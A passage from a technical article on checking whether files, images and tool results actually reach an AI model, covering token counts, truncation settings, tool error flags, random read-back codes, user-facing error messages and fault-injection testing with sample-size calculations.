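Early checks still save time. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that loses one message in 100. A file of 100 messages would arrive whole only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so it is better to resend each lost message than the whole file. Similarly, a check on the user's phone can prevent a long upload of a damaged file, but the program still needs a check at the receiving end.

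### Counting what arrived

Token counts come close to confirming that the provider received an input, because the provider calculates them from the request, regardless of what the model writes. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, every response from Claude reports how many tokens the request used. A developer who knows how many tokens an image should add can use this count to tell whether the request included it.

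An X-ray of 2000 by 1500 pixels adds 3,888 tokens on recent Claude models. If the response reports 40 tokens in total, the request contained no X-ray. GPT-6 Astra keeps the full size by default, so the X-ray takes up 63 × 47 = 2,961 squares, which OpenAI multiplies by 1.2 for billing to get 3,554 tokens. At the "low" detail setting, the same X-ray shrinks to 512 by 384 pixels and adds only 231 tokens, so the count would also show if somebody had chosen "low" by mistake.

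Programs can also ask for a token count before they send a request. OpenAI describes its count as exactly what the model will receive, including images and files. Anthropic's *Token counting* describes a similar service, but it doesn't accept images or documents referenced by web address or file identifier, so the program has to put the file itself in the request. An earlier version of *Token counting* warned that the count is an estimate that may be slightly off, so a check should allow a small margin.

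An advance count also covers a separate request. If a bug drops the image between the count and the real request, only the count returned with the answer will show it. The returned count is therefore the better check, though it arrives too late to avoid running the model.

Token counts can mislead developers in two ways. If a program reuses stored parts of an earlier request, Anthropic splits the count into three numbers, and a program that reads only one of them may wrongly treat a document as missing. Counts also differ between models, and Anthropic says the same text has produced roughly 30% more tokens since Claude Opus 4.7 than on earlier models. If a developer recorded 100,000 tokens for a document on an old model, a new model should count about 130,000, so the document could lose 23% of its text and still reach the old figure.

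The developer should also choose settings that report an oversized input instead of trimming it. When the input alone is too long for Claude, Anthropic rejects an API request with the message "prompt is too long". Chat apps can instead drop the oldest parts of a conversation to make room, so an app might lose a document without warning where the API would have returned an error.

OpenAI lets programmers choose what happens when a request is too long. According to OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for its Ruby library, the request fails by default, but the "auto" setting removes items from the beginning of the conversation. People often attach a file at the beginning and then ask questions about it, so the file may be among the first items removed.

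Programmers have a similar choice with images. Anthropic's service normally shrinks an image that is too large for the model, but a programmer can mark the image so that the service returns an error instead. The error is better for an X-ray with a possible hairline fracture, because the program can then crop the image to the relevant bone and keep the detail.

A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, shows how counting tokens can expose a fault that the documentation doesn't describe. A user found that with truncation set to "auto", GPT-5.2 counted only about 72,000 tokens of a text of roughly 100,000, although the full text was well below the model's limit. Another participant tried a synthetic text of 700,146 characters. The count was 136,958 tokens with truncation disabled and 72,002 with "auto", so "auto" had apparently dropped 47% of the text without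 an error.

When the participant split 700,000 characters into two messages of equal length, the two settings gave the same count. That suggests a limit on the length of a single message. These are users' own tests, and one participant noted that the count might be wrong and the model might have received everything. Asking the model to repeat something from the start and end of the text would have helped to check this.

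### Errors from tools

Many programs connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for how tools describe themselves and return results. Under the protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool that fails returns an explanation and a flag, isError, set to true. The calling program should pass the explanation on to the model. In one example, the explanation gives the model what it needs to try again: "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025."

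If a program requests a tool that doesn't exist, or the server breaks down, the server instead returns a *protocol error*. The calling program may show this error to the model but doesn't have to, and in the software that Model Context Protocol's *Errors* documents, the model never receives it. If the program then gives the model an empty result, that result could mean either that the call failed or that it found nothing. It is safer to put every failure into the model's context as an explicit error.

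Model Context Protocol's proposal *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* has already changed the standard in this direction for one kind of failure. When a model calls a tool with an invalid value, such as a date in the past, the tool now returns an error that the model can read and correct.

The flag works only if the tool detects its own failure. A search that skips half its records will normally return isError as false. For this reason the standard also lets a tool publish an *output schema*, a description of the fields each result must contain, and recommends that the calling program check results against it. If a weather tool's schema requires a temperature and a humidity, code can reject a result without the humidity, but this check won't catch a temperature that is ten degrees too high, and an empty list will usually pass as valid.

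A developer can design the schema to catch more. For example, it can require a tool that returns sales records to also state how many records the database holds for that period. If the tool reports 400 records but returns 200, code can stop the model from presenting a partial sum as the total. The count has to come from the database, because counting the returned records would not show that any were missing. The Model Context Protocol also lets a tool attach the time its data last changed, which code can use to reject an outdated account balance.

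Tools that the provider runs need checking too. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, each file search in a response has a status, which can be "incomplete" or "failed". A program that reads only the model's text will miss this status. The response includes the passages that the search found only if the developer requests them.

### Asking the model to confirm receipt

People who use a chat app can't see error flags, so they may ask, "Did you get the file?" The question suggests that they sent one, and a model can easily answer "yes" even if nothing arrived. In Asadi and colleagues' experiments, a false note that an attachment was present made mirages more common, and a user's question may have a similar effect.

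Suppose that 1% of files go missing, and that the model says yes 99% of the time when it has the file and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The chance that the file is missing after a "yes" is

0.01 × 0.60 / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.6%.

The answer has barely changed the odds. (The 60% is only an illustration.) A "no" would be much stronger evidence of a problem.

Asking the model how many pages the file has is better, because the user can compare the answer with the real number. But the model may guess, and if half of a clinic's letters have two pages, a guess of "two" will be right half the time. A model that has the file may also miscount, and a correct count doesn't show that the pages are legible.

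A random code gives much stronger evidence. The software adds six random digits to the file, asks the model to include them in its answer, and compares the digits in the answer with its own copy. A model without the file has one chance in a million of guessing them. If 1% of files are again missing, the chance that the file is missing after a correct code is about one in 100 million.

The code must not appear anywhere else in the request, such as in the question or the file name. It should also be new every time, so that the digits won't match if the software substitutes an older image or another user's file. The check can't detect that the user chose the wrong file, because the software will put a code on whatever the user selects.

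A correct code is evidence only about the part of the file that contains it. If a 300-page document has codes only on its first and last pages, the middle could be missing and both codes would still be there. With a code on every thirtieth page, any gap of 30 pages or more would remove at least one, but a single missing page would have only a 1 in 30 chance of having a code.

OpenAI sends a PDF to its vision models as both extracted text and pictures of the pages, so a model could repeat a code written as ordinary text without having received any of the pictures. To test whether an X-ray on the page arrived, the software has to draw the code's digits into the X-ray itself, preferably on a strip along the edge so that they don't cover the bone. If shrinking the image makes the digits illegible, the check will raise an alarm, which may be justified when looking for a fine fracture but needless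 for a large one.

The program should ask for the code and the answer in the same request. If it asks for the code first and then builds a new request for the real question, it has tested only the first request. Even when both come in the same reply, a correct code shows only that the model could read that part of the input, and the model may still have guessed the diagnosis.

### What to tell the user

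When a check finds a fault, the user needs to know what arrived and what to do next. For a question about a fracture, suitable messages would be:

- Missing: "I don't see an X-ray in this conversation. Please attach it and send your question again."
- Unreadable: "Your X-ray arrived, but it is completely black, so I can't look for a fracture. Please export it again and check that you can see the bones before you send it."
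- Wrong file: "The image you sent is a shop receipt. Please send the X-ray you are asking about."
- Wrong patient: "This X-ray belongs to record 20417, but record 20714 is open. Which patient do you mean?"

The first message doesn't specify the cause, but if the software has identified the cause, the message should include it. ChatGPT accepts images of up to 20 MB, according to OpenAI, so a user with a 25 MB image should be told about the limit, because sending the same file again won't help.

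The program should read the details of an error before it reports that a file is damaged. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists error 400 as a problem with the format or content of a request, but the service also returns a 400 when a customer reaches a spending limit. If the program then tells a patient that the X-ray is damaged, the patient might export it repeatedly for no reason.

If only part of a document arrived, the message should identify that part. A message such as "I have the first 100 of 300 pages, and the test results may be in the rest" lets the user decide whether to continue. If the system simply refused, the user would miss any answer that the first 100 pages might contain.

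### Which checks have evidence behind them

Researchers have had good results using pixel measurements to detect blank images, speech detectors to identify silent recordings, and explicit error messages to report tool failures. But Chandradevan and colleagues found that some models still answer from memory after a search tool reports failure. So when a lookup of a private record fails, the surrounding code should stop the model from answering.

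The evidence for comparing token counts is more limited. It consists of the forum users' tests, which found one apparent fault in one family of models.

The remaining recommendations rest on engineering reasoning. These include warning about a forgotten attachment, matching checksums with patient records, requiring tools to report a total, reading back random codes, and the wording of the messages. The end-to-end argument is also reasoning, supported by cases such as the faulty gateway. The logic of each check is simple, but a developer still has to measure, on the finished system, how often it interrupts users with valid files.

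### A fault-injection test

A fault-injection test for inputs starts with questions whose answers the developer knows, and asks each one in six versions. For the question "Is there a fracture in this X-ray?", they could be:

| Version | How to make it | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Send the X-ray unchanged | Answer the question |
| Missing | Upload the X-ray, but leave it out of the request | Ask for the X-ray |
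| Blank | Make every pixel black | Report that the image is blank |
| Damaged | Overwrite bytes in the middle of the file | Report the damage |
| Truncated | Delete the end of the file, including the part that shows the fracture | Report that the image is incomplete |
| Wrong | Send a receipt, or another patient's X-ray | Report the mismatch |

The wording of the question and all the settings stay the same, so that only the input can explain a difference in the answers. The truncated version has to be missing something needed to answer the question. If the fracture is still visible in the upper half, an answer with a warning is reasonable. The developer should confirm by hand that the part of each damaged file needed for the answer is unreadable. When the input is another patient's X-ray, the test system needs a record number or similar information to compare.

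A test of these checks should use the same route as real requests, from the user's upload button to the reply on the screen. Deleting the image from a finished request tests the model but not the upload software. Repeating the test with the software checks turned off also shows what the model would do if they failed.

The developer then calculates two rates:

false-answer rate = invalid inputs that received an answer / all invalid inputs

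false-abstention rate = valid inputs that the system declined / all valid inputs

A correct guess about a missing X-ray still counts as a false answer, but an answer that describes the fault and uses only the legible part of the input does not. The developer should report the false-answer rate separately for each fault, because a system that catches every black image may miss most wrong images. The developer should also report accuracy on valid inputs, because a check that shrinks or alters images could lower it.

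If a model judges the replies, a person should check a sample of its verdicts. Recording whether the system named the right fault is also useful, because the user's next step depends on which fault is named.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system receives 200 invalid inputs and gives no false answers. Its true false-answer rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean result satisfies

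(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so np is about −ln 0.05 = 3.0 and

p ≈ 3 / n.

If 200 trials produce no failures, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1.5% (3 / 200), but can't rule out a rate of 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one of the 200 trials fails, the upper limit rises to about 2.4%.

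The 1.5% limit applies to the whole group of trials. If the 200 invalid inputs consist of 40 for each of the five faults, a clean result for black images alone is consistent with a true rate as high as about 7%. To get the 1.5% limit for every fault, the developer needs 200 inputs of each kind, or 1,000 in all.

The sample of valid inputs should be even larger, because almost every real request is valid. If a system declined none of 200 valid inputs, its true rate of false abstention could still be as high as 1.5%, or almost 150 needless refusals in a service where 9,900 of every 10,000 requests are valid. If it declined none of 3,000, the upper limit would be about 10 refusals.

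The trials also have to be independent. Asking ten questions 20 times each produces 200 replies, but a model may treat the same question the same way every time. If it does, the developer has only ten independent results, and ten successes allow a true failure rate of up to 26% by the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for so few trials. A better test uses 200 different questions with 200 different files, drawn from the kinds of request the service receives.

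A good result applies only to the faults and software versions tested. Providers change their models, limits and default settings, often when the developer's own code hasn't changed. Developers can run a small set of the test inputs every day to catch sudden changes, such as a new limit that drops half of every long document, and repeat the full test before they start using each new model.
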